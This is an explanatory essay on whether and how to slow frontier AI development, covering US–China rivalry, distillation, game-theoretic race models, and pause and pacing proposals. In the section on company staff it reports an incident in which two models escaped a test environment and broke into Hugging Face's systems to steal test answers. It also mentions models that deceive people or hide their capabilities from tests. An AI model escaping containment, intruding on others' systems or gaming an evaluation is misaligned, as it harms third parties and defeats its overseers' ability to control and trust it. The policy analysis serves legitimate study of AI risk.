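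A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Moonshot attributes the gains in its earlier model, Kimi K3, to original architectural changes. The Chinese columnist She Zongming (佘, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that Moonshot improved on K3 even after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Chinese companies can make progress without copying, though Moonshot could have trained on answers collected before then, and nobody outside the company can easily check.

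If the US official is right, American capabilities researchers are helping China as well as their own employers. Each new American model gives Chinese developers a better one to distill, so part of any advance soon appears in Chinese models. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, so the advance may still widen the American lead, but by less than its full size. China would also find it harder to overtake the Americans if they stopped, because it would have no better American models to distill. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

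People who argue from rivalry therefore have to decide whether China mostly copies American models or mostly innovates. If it mostly copies, American progress speeds it up and a pause would slow it down. If it mostly innovates, it could overtake the United States during a pause, but then stopping distillation would do little to protect the American lead. China probably does some of both, and American developers borrow too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

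### What would a Chinese lead mean?

The people who most fear a Chinese lead expect advanced AI to change the balance of power far more than earlier weapons did. A state with much better AI could design weapons faster than its enemies could respond, break into their computer networks, and run its economy with little human labour. It could also watch all its citizens at once. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but a government whose police and army were mostly AI might never fall.

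Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit the risk of permanent authoritarian rule. Some of them consider extinction so much worse than tyranny that nothing else matters, and others doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence, in which case it hardly matters who builds it. Carlsmith doesn't think either reason justifies ignoring the risk. He accepts that some ways of slowing AI would make such rule more likely, for example if democracies restricted their own companies and nobody restricted China's.

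However, a government can use a superintelligence to dominate others only if it can control the system. If a Chinese superintelligence had a 60% chance of killing everyone, including the Chinese government, China would dominate the world in at most 40% of cases. "Misaligned superintelligence does not respect borders," Carlsmith writes. A ruling party determined to stay in power has at least as much reason as an elected government to avoid building something that could take that power away.

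An American victory could be dangerous too. One of Carlsmith's main worries about slowing AI is that a single country, even a democracy, might enforce the limits through overwhelming military power. Elections and courts are good reasons to trust the United States more than China with such power, but weaker reasons to trust any government with permanent supremacy.

### How racing affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition leads developers to take risks. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

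Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain equals the loss, which happens when

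s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. With two teams and enmity of only 0.5, neither cuts any precautions. The table applies the paper's formulas to these cases and to cases where teams know more about capabilities, with µ = 1 throughout.

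| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts precautions, and a leader that knows its rival is close risks being overtaken if it takes many precautions. Frequent reports on the gap between American and Chinese models could therefore do some harm, although governments also need to know how capable their rivals are in order to trust an agreement.

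The model also supports the claim that a lead allows more safety. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If it took more precautions, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own and overtake. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2 when e = 1, and 0.4 when e = 0.5. The leader can therefore become safer either by getting further ahead or by making the rivalry less hostile, which lowers e. Campaigning for a bigger American lead by saying that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction may widen the lead, but it also pushes e towards 1.

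The actual risk is unlikely to match any number in the table. The model leaves out agreements between teams and assumes that precautions always slow a team down. In the model, the race becomes much safer as µ rises, because cutting precautions then helps a team far less than being good at building AI. America's advantage in computing power might put the real race in this safer range.

### Would both countries prefer to wait?

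Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each hunter would rather hunt a stag if the other does too, but would rather catch a hare alone than wait for a partner who doesn't come.

In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a future led by your country is worth 1, and a future the two countries shape together is worth w. If you expect the rival to rush, it makes sense to rush first, since that lowers the risk of extinction and gives you a better future if people survive. If you expect the rival to wait, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 × w, so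 waiting is better if w is above about 0.56.

Suppose the shared future is halfway in value between one led by your country and one led by the rival. If the rival waits, waiting is better than rushing as long as a future led by the rival is worth more than about a ninth of one led by your country. Only someone who thinks that life under Chinese AI would be barely better than extinction should rush even if China waits. If both governments think this way about each other, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

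In a stag hunt, the outcome can depend on what each side expects the other to do. If American officials are sure that China will race, they will race too, and China will have good reason to do the same. Carlsmith warns that such predictions can be self-fulfilling. But he notes that a government might not believe that superintelligence is dangerous, or might value winning above almost everything else. That government would race even if it expected its rival to wait, and a rival that waited would fall behind.

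### What China has said and done

China's government has called for international cooperation on AI without offering to slow down. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, and the government published an action plan that combined safety rules with wider development and use of AI. That month, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, met in Shanghai and called for international red lines, verifiable by governments, on dangerous AI.

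When American officials complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts defended it as a standard technique. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, the Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. In its documents, the Chinese government also encourages distillation, though it doesn't tell companies to copy American models. It wants to make AI cheap enough to use throughout manufacturing.

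So China probably would keep developing AI if American companies stopped, but it is less clear whether it would race towards superintelligence. A government that wants cheap AI in its factories could get much of that from smaller models, and fear of falling behind the United States may be one of its main reasons to build larger ones.

Chinese observers also have reasons to distrust American AI companies. The columnist She Zongming notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made a show of calling for a slowdown in frontier AI while taking turns releasing stronger models in September and October. A columnist doesn't speak for the government, but a Chinese official who saw the same releases might well conclude that American companies would use a Chinese pause to get further ahead.

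### When the most optimistic actor decides

Even if China and the United States both wanted to wait, someone else might not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the whole world is affected. The unilateralist's curse is that when any one of many actors can do something, whoever most overestimates its value decides for everybody.

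The curse can arise even if everyone means well and nobody is biased. Suppose a project would do harm, and each actor's estimate of its value is off by a random amount. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project good, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

where N is the number of actors. This comes to about 50% for four actors and 97% for twenty. "Someone will build it anyway" could therefore be true of superintelligence even if almost every company and government correctly judged it too dangerous.

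Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people tempted to act alone should ask what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same step and rejected it. The most likely explanation may be that they have overestimated the project's value, so they should go ahead only if they expect it to do much more good than harm. A government that decides to build superintelligence because it is sure it can control the system should ask itself the same question.

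Fear of a rival can also persuade people to act alone. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany would probably build a bomb, so he told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

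The unilateralist's curse doesn't fully answer the argument from rivalry, because the model assumes that a project has the same value whoever carries it out. People who want America to win think it matters a great deal who does. The curse can also work against caution, since one country that refuses to join a global pause can ruin it for everyone else. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, goes further and defends people who act without waiting for general agreement. But a researcher who refuses to build superintelligence leaves everyone else free to continue, while anyone who builds it exposes everyone to the danger.

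### Can one engineer affect the race?

In the earlier example, one engineer's refusal to do capabilities research slowed progress by about 32 minutes over three years. Suppose that only American companies lost this time, and that the race could end with anything from a one-year American lead to a one-year Chinese lead, all equally likely. The refusal would then have about a 30 in a million chance of letting China finish first.

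If a Chinese superintelligence were ten percentage points more likely to cause extinction, as in Carlsmith's example, the refusal would add three in a million to the risk. When the risk was 50%, the same refusal lowered it by that amount by giving safety researchers more time. Any harm from authoritarian rule would be in addition to this. An engineer who thinks 32 minutes matters for safety therefore can't say it is too short to matter in the race with China.

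These assumptions favor the argument, though. If Chinese companies pick up half of every American advance, the 30 chances in a million become 15. If the United States is certain to finish at least a month ahead, 32 minutes can't change who wins. American companies have about seven times as much computing power as China, so they are more likely to win comfortably than an even spread of outcomes implies. Buterin's objection to racing companies applies here too, since an engineer in Beijing could make the same calculation about American dominance.

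An engineer who mainly fears a Chinese victory can help prevent one in other ways. Securing model weights against theft, detecting large-scale distillation and enforcing export controls on chips could lengthen the American lead without making American models more capable.

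## Can a pause avoid one-sided restraint?

Three defences of working on AI assume that others will go on building it: someone else would take the job, it is better to stay at a careful company, and it is important to keep ahead of China. None of these is an argument against everyone stopping together. One person can't push a stalled car off a railway crossing and has no duty to try alone, but should still shout for help and push when others arrive. Similarly, a researcher who sees no point in resigning may still have a duty to support a joint stop. That support can require much less than resigning, perhaps only signing a public statement or telling politicians the truth about what the company is building.

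The joint stop would do far more harm through delay than a single resignation. In the earlier example, one engineer's departure delayed AI by about 32 minutes, partly because replacements did most of that engineer's work. If everyone stops for a year, there are no replacements, and all of AI's benefits could come a year late, causing at most 62 million extra deaths. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% and safety research lowers it by a tenth each year, the same year saves 400 million lives in expectation. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost is more than six to one, the same as for the lone engineer. Coordination therefore removes the objection that refusing is futile, but it doesn't make the delay easier to justify. Supporters of a pause also can't say, as someone who resigns alone can, that the cures will arrive almost as soon anyway.

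### From a six-month pause to a treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a pause if the labs didn't act quickly. The labs carried on. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, and he compares using them to study alignment with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

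*Coordinated Pausing*, another early proposal, has a narrower trigger. All frontier developers would pause certain research and development if tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. No one would have to stop without evidence of danger, but the scheme depends on tests that can detect these capabilities even when a model tries to hide them.

The Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The ban would leave most present uses of AI alone, including specialised medical tools. But the statement doesn't set out how anyone would detect a violation, or where ordinary capabilities research ends and the development of superintelligence begins. An engineer could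 sign it and still accept the pre-training job, on the grounds that the next model won't be superintelligent.

Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid this problem by controlling the hardware. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest a treaty under which nobody could keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring, whereas a frontier company uses many thousands. They would also ban research into more efficient training methods, because such methods would let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips. As a last resort, governments would destroy illegal data centres by force. The treaty would be hard to evade, but it would also hold back more medical research than the other proposals and require governments to threaten war. The treaty is at least technically conceivable, because frontier AI needs enormous amounts of computing power. Carlsmith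 (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers the very specific supply chain for the chips a significant source of leverage for restraining AI.

### What the companies' own staff asked for

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow AI development in case AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. It also warned that slowing down unilaterally could backfire if less careful developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that two models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

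A few days later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools for pacing automated AI research. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

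On the first day, 1,134 AI staff signed a request to the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A day later, there were over 1,200 signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of them don't want a pause but do want to be able to slow down later with the support of a third party.

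In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it is today. They want to prevent a sudden acceleration once AI systems take over most AI research. Under this kind of slowdown, patients would get new treatments sooner than at today's pace, and would lose only what an even faster and more dangerous acceleration might have brought them.

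Other signatories are far more worried. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, thinks there is about a 40% chance of an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction. Someone who believes that and still works at a frontier company needs a reason, and many signatories suggest the same one. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that going slower would provide much-needed time but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This is probably true, but each company is one of those unwilling actors, so the argument does more to explain why the companies continue than to justify it.

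The employees sacrifice very little by signing, but their signatures may still have an effect. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to create "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. If the race is a stag hunt, such knowledge could matter a lot, because an executive who knows that senior people at rival companies also want a way to slow down has less reason to assume that nobody would follow.

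### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei published two essays on pacing in the autumn. In September he wrote that two things had convinced him that companies must slow down. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he blames for the recent acceleration. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

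Amodei proposed three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, as Anthropic has already agreed to do. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

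The second step needs government help, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, also quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests a narrow exemption that would let companies share safety practices and enforce coordinated delays.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists five elements of a law Amodei outlined in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. The government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it, and a qualified agency could extend that wait substantially.

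Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly go beyond. He also thinks companies that comply with the law should still have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes three ways to slow AI: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a company must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress it may make at a time. Input limits are easy to measure and agree on, but fairly easy to cheat. Safety standards make the delay depend on the danger, but someone has to judge whether a model is safe enough. Limits on progress avoid that judgement, but make a careful company wait as long as a reckless one. Leicht would combine all three.

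Critics think Amodei expects too much from careful management. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz complains that he gives no argument for this. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If one or two extra years would be enough, as Amodei suggested in September, American law might provide much of that time.

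### Six weeks or three days?

Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. It has also put off pre-training its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No safety or security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if necessary.

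Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project modelled the delay, and its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later. Lifland adds that this estimate is probably slightly too low.

Amodei's six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, while Lifland's two to three days is how much later dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's figure is much smaller because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still improve their methods and refine existing models, perhaps with the computing power that the big run would have used, so the run that starts in January should be more efficient than one that started in November would have been. Investors and rivals can use Amodei's figure to judge how much of its lead Anthropic may be risking, and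 governments can use Lifland's to judge how much extra time they have to prepare.

The waiting period is shorter than the training delay but should have a larger effect. It delays each model's use in building the next, so its effect grows with each generation. If companies kept to 14 days throughout the coming acceleration, Lifland expects full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the white-collar milestone by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic has so far adopted the 14-day rule only as an experiment.

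Although the figure for the training delay is small, the delay gives Anthropic six weeks to make this model safer and its weights more secure, whatever the rest of the field does. If dangerous capabilities and new cures are both held up by three days, the delay leads to at most about half a million deaths, compared with seven million if they are held up for the full six weeks. Six weeks of work on the safety of a leading model might well be worth more than three days of general safety research. But that work protects people only from Anthropic's model, and a rival's model could still escape control.

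### Pausing first and waiting for others

Companies often say that they can't pause alone because they would lose the race. Irving's proposal of 3 November avoids this problem by having a company move its staff to alignment and product work for a while, then resume the paused work if its rivals don't follow. The company could pause either its frontier training runs or all its capabilities research. Irving thinks it should define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, because this is much easier and less disruptive than agreeing on a definition with rivals. It could tighten the definition later as others joined in.

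A company that pauses temporarily keeps its staff, computers and customers. If no other company pauses, it has lost weeks or months of progress but can go back to work. The pause also tests the claim that rivals would carry on regardless, which nobody can settle while every company is racing.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if superintelligence has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and only 60% when a rival does. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic has a 40% chance of finishing first, and that a joint slowdown would raise the chance of success to 90%. If Anthropic carries on, the overall chance of success is 68%. If it leaves the race permanently and nobody follows, the chance falls to 60%. Leaving therefore raises the overall chance of success only if it has more than about a 27% chance of causing a joint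 slowdown that wouldn't otherwise happen.

Suppose instead that Anthropic pauses for two months. If nobody follows, its chance of finishing first drops to 30% and the overall chance of success is 66%, two points lower than if it had carried on. The pause is worthwhile if it has more than about an 8% chance of leading to a joint slowdown. Someone who agrees with the commenter that Anthropic is safer than its rivals could therefore oppose a permanent withdrawal and still support a temporary pause.

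Irving's plan comes out ahead in the calculation if a temporary pause is about as likely as a permanent one to persuade others. But it may be less likely to, because rivals could simply wait for the company to give up the pause. A pause that stops only large training runs might also be a weak signal, if it affects the company's progress as little as Anthropic's six-week delay did. Stopping all capabilities research would slow the company more and be more convincing.

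Companies could each promise to pause if the others do, so that nobody has to go first. Irving doesn't think this would be easier than getting one company to pause alone, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies don't usually do. For example, if a rival cancelled one large run but continued with hundreds of small experiments, a company would have to decide whether that counts as a pause, whether it will last, and whether its own pause would affect what the rival does.

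Irving's company also has to interpret its rivals' behaviour when it decides whether to resume. But it stays paused while the evidence is unclear, whereas under a promise to follow, everyone keeps racing.

Irving told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours that an agreement among fewer than ten people, mainly company heads and national leaders, could probably slow AI down. He added that the company heads don't want to hear arguments for acting alone. In the summer, Irving had argued that the situation was too dangerous for anyone to rationally do capabilities research at a frontier company. Mowshowitz wasn't yet convinced, but had become much less confident that Irving was wrong.

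Employees could also pledge to stop capabilities work for a set number of months if enough employees of every frontier company pledge the same, as *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes. During those months, they could take leave or do only safety research. A website would publish the number of pledges from each company without naming the company, and would keep the signatories' names secret until enough people had signed. This avoids much of the ambiguity that Irving describes, because the pause depends on reaching a specified number of pledges.

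The pledge would suit an engineer who would stop with a thousand others but sees no point in stopping alone. But employees might lose their jobs, and foreign staff on some American visas would have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China could face worse. The pledge also needs people from every company, and the least worried company may have the fewest volunteers. And as AI systems do more of the research, a strike by humans would slow it less.

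### Could a country go first?

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to do something similar. According to Lifland, the country should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, the United States would resume development, moving as slowly as it could without losing the race.

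Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States might therefore be able to pause for a few months without losing its lead. That would be long enough to start negotiations, but probably not to finish a treaty with inspections. Chinese officials have called for cooperation but have not offered to slow down, so by pausing, the United States would be testing their intentions at some risk to its lead.

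Carlsmith is more hopeful about restraint within a country than between countries. A government can make all its companies follow the same rules, and one of its main jobs is to solve problems that companies can't solve separately. No such authority exists for the whole world, and Carlsmith isn't sure there should be one, because of the power it would have. Treaties and international inspections are weaker but safer alternatives. Countries might also agree to build data centres that are easy to attack, so that each could stop the others if the agreement broke down.

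The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who stops | What stops | For how long | How others check | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | All AI labs | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No method specified | The end of the agreed period |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Everyone | Developing superintelligence | No fixed period | No method specified | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
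| Yudkowsky and Soares | Every country | Large-scale training and research into more efficient methods | No fixed period | International monitoring of chips | No date set |
| Waiting period proposed by Amodei | American frontier companies | Using a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days per model at first | Evaluators inside companies | The end of the waiting period |
| Irving | One company, then others | Frontier training or all capabilities research | Depends on rivals | The company defines its own pause at first | Rivals' failure to follow |
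| AI Futures Project | The United States, then others | AI research and development | Depends on negotiations | Terms of a later agreement | Failed talks and a China determined to race |
| Employees' pledge | Staff at every frontier company | Their own capabilities work | An agreed number of months | Verified employment and published totals | The end of the agreed period |

Under Amodei's rules, the engineer with the pre-training offer could do the job and would only have to wait before using each new model. Under Irving's plan, the engineer would work on alignment or products until the company resumed. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty, the job wouldn't exist.

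### Would the extra time make AI safer?

Even a pause that everyone joined could fail. Bostrom warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good, and Carlsmith helps explain why. He thinks developing AI safely depends on progress in safety research, the ability to judge how dangerous a system is, and the ability to hold back when necessary. Holding back only gives people time, so a pause delays the danger without reducing it if safety researchers can't use that time or nobody can tell when it is safe to continue.

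*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that safety research stalls without new models to study. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and spent their time on theory, philosophical arguments and toy examples. This is a good objection to having paused in 2019, but it is much weaker now, because researchers can study models that deceive people and break into computers, and few would claim to understand these models fully. The objection would become stronger again if a pause lasted for decades.

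Carlsmith argues that if governments shut down almost all AI development, as the strictest proposals would require, they may also shut down the alignment research that the pause was supposed to make time for. Some of that research needs a lot of computing power and produces methods that make AI more capable. A workable pause therefore has to allow some dangerous research under supervision, which makes it harder to enforce.

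A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year. If companies keep buying chips during a two-year pause, they might then go straight to a run sixteen times larger than the last one, and society would have no chance to adapt to the models in between. Better training methods discovered during the pause would make the jump bigger. According to one comment on *AI pause will likely backfire*, powerful AI would arrive later, but "crunch time", the critical period just before it, would be shorter.

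Shortening the critical period could cancel the benefit of a pause, because safety research may be most productive then. In an earlier example, research just before superintelligence reduced the risk about 6.6 times as fast as research now. On those figures, a pause that delayed superintelligence by six months would do more harm than good if it shortened the critical period by more than about a month.

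Governments could prevent much of the jump by lifting the limits gradually, for example by allowing runs to grow only fourfold in the first year after a pause. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, and could use the chips they had to run existing models for customers. In Astral Codex Ten's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an opponent keeps treating a joint pause as if America would be pausing alone. The supporter points out that people in both America and China could go on using existing models. The danger of a jump is therefore a better argument for controlling how a pause ends than for never starting one, though it counts more heavily against a pause that companies expect to end suddenly.

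Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary restraint can help a lot, and that people should at least develop the means to slow down before they know whether they will need to. He writes that if someone admits humanity might survive only by slowing down, but still opposes every way of doing so, their plan for that case is "to die". But he accepts that restraint can do more harm than good if it gives too much power to one government, lets an authoritarian state take the lead, or provokes a political backlash without making AI safer. Continuing AI development might then be the better choice, even though the danger would remain.

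### Would AI development ever start again?

Some people fear that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on cheaper computing and rising investment, and that investment depends on momentum. A pause would scare investors away, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, because everyone alive would eventually die without it.

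Katja Grace disagrees in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that there is little risk of people failing to restart AI for an extremely long time. She compares this fear to that of someone on fire who doesn't want to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She thinks future people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say.

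Grace is probably right that a pause wouldn't be permanent. Even on wolajacy's account, computing would keep getting cheaper, so restarting would take less investment. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a $10 billion training run would cost about $625 million after ten years. Funding for AI research has also recovered before, after collapsing in the 1970s and again around 1990.

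At most, a ten-year delay would mean 620 million deaths that AI could have prevented, so someone who takes a person-affecting view can worry about even a temporary collapse in investment. Rules can also outlive the reasons for them, especially when the people they harm don't know that they would have been cured. A law that expired unless legislators renewed it would reduce that danger, but it wouldn't bring back investors, who might see each renewal date as another risk.

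### Who checks the companies?

Most steps companies have taken so far depend on trusting their word. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pre-training and would now use its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but it relies on employees who own company shares and may lose their jobs.

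AI companies' earlier promises to pause are a reason for doubt. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders sent the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a letter, reproduced by Mowshowitz, demanding that they pause and reminding them of their companies' promises. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, and in 2025 OpenAI and Meta had each said they would stop development if a model reached a critical level of danger without adequate safeguards. Each company could decide for itself when its promise applied. OpenAI did declare that one of its models had reached the critical level and locked it down, but still planned to release it soon.

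Embedded evaluators would make such promises easier to check, because they could see whether a training run had stopped and what staff were doing instead. But evaluators invited by the company can only report what they find. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous training and releases, even though officials would have to make disputed judgements with poor measures of risk, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the dangers of their own work. Nolan reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that holds all of them to the same rules at the same time.

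Carlsmith compares AI with commercial flight and nuclear power, where companies have to make a detailed case that their work is safe. He thinks it should be illegal to proceed with AI that could kill everyone until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear standards. An engineer could campaign for that law while working at a frontier company. Unlike a resignation, the law would bind the next applicant for the engineer's job and every rival company in the country.

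## Can researchers advance the benefits without the dangers?

An engineer who turns down a job pre-training large language models can instead train models of proteins, find security flaws in software or study why AI systems misbehave. If such work can produce cures and make software and AI systems safer without bringing superintelligence closer, the engineer can still provide some of the benefits that critics say are delayed by refusing to build more capable general AI.

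### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. He called this strategy differential technological development. In biology, it meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors quickly and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He thought people probably could not stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could still influence how fast each technology arrived, and perhaps in what order.

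The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive in the end. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to begin long sea voyages before they invented vaccines. Earlier vaccines could have prevented the massive epidemics that followed the first voyages to the Americas.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted the idea for governments, funders and companies. In a summary of the paper, they divide technologies into four types. The table gives an example of each from climate change and another from AI.

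| Type | What it does | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Does harm or could cause a catastrophe | Coal power stations | Training a larger general model |
| Safety | Changes a risky technology to make it less harmful | Carbon capture | Alignment research |
| Defensive | Protects people without changing the risky technology | Flood barriers | Fixing software flaws before attackers find them |
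| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | A specialised model that designs drugs |

Substitutes could provide some of the benefits that a refusal delays. Safety and defensive technologies reduce the danger even if frontier companies carry on.

People can accept the principle and still disagree about which technologies are dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because he expected self-replicating nanomachines to be a grave threat and thought a superintelligence could help people defend against them. He also argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. Someone who fears AI more than nanotechnology can use the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion.

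### Buterin's defensive version

Vitalik Buterin proposed his own version, "d/acc", in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The name is a reply to "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants nearly all technology to advance faster. Buterin writes that the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. His examples include air filters that stop infections spreading indoors, software that is much harder to hack, and tools that help people judge what to believe online.

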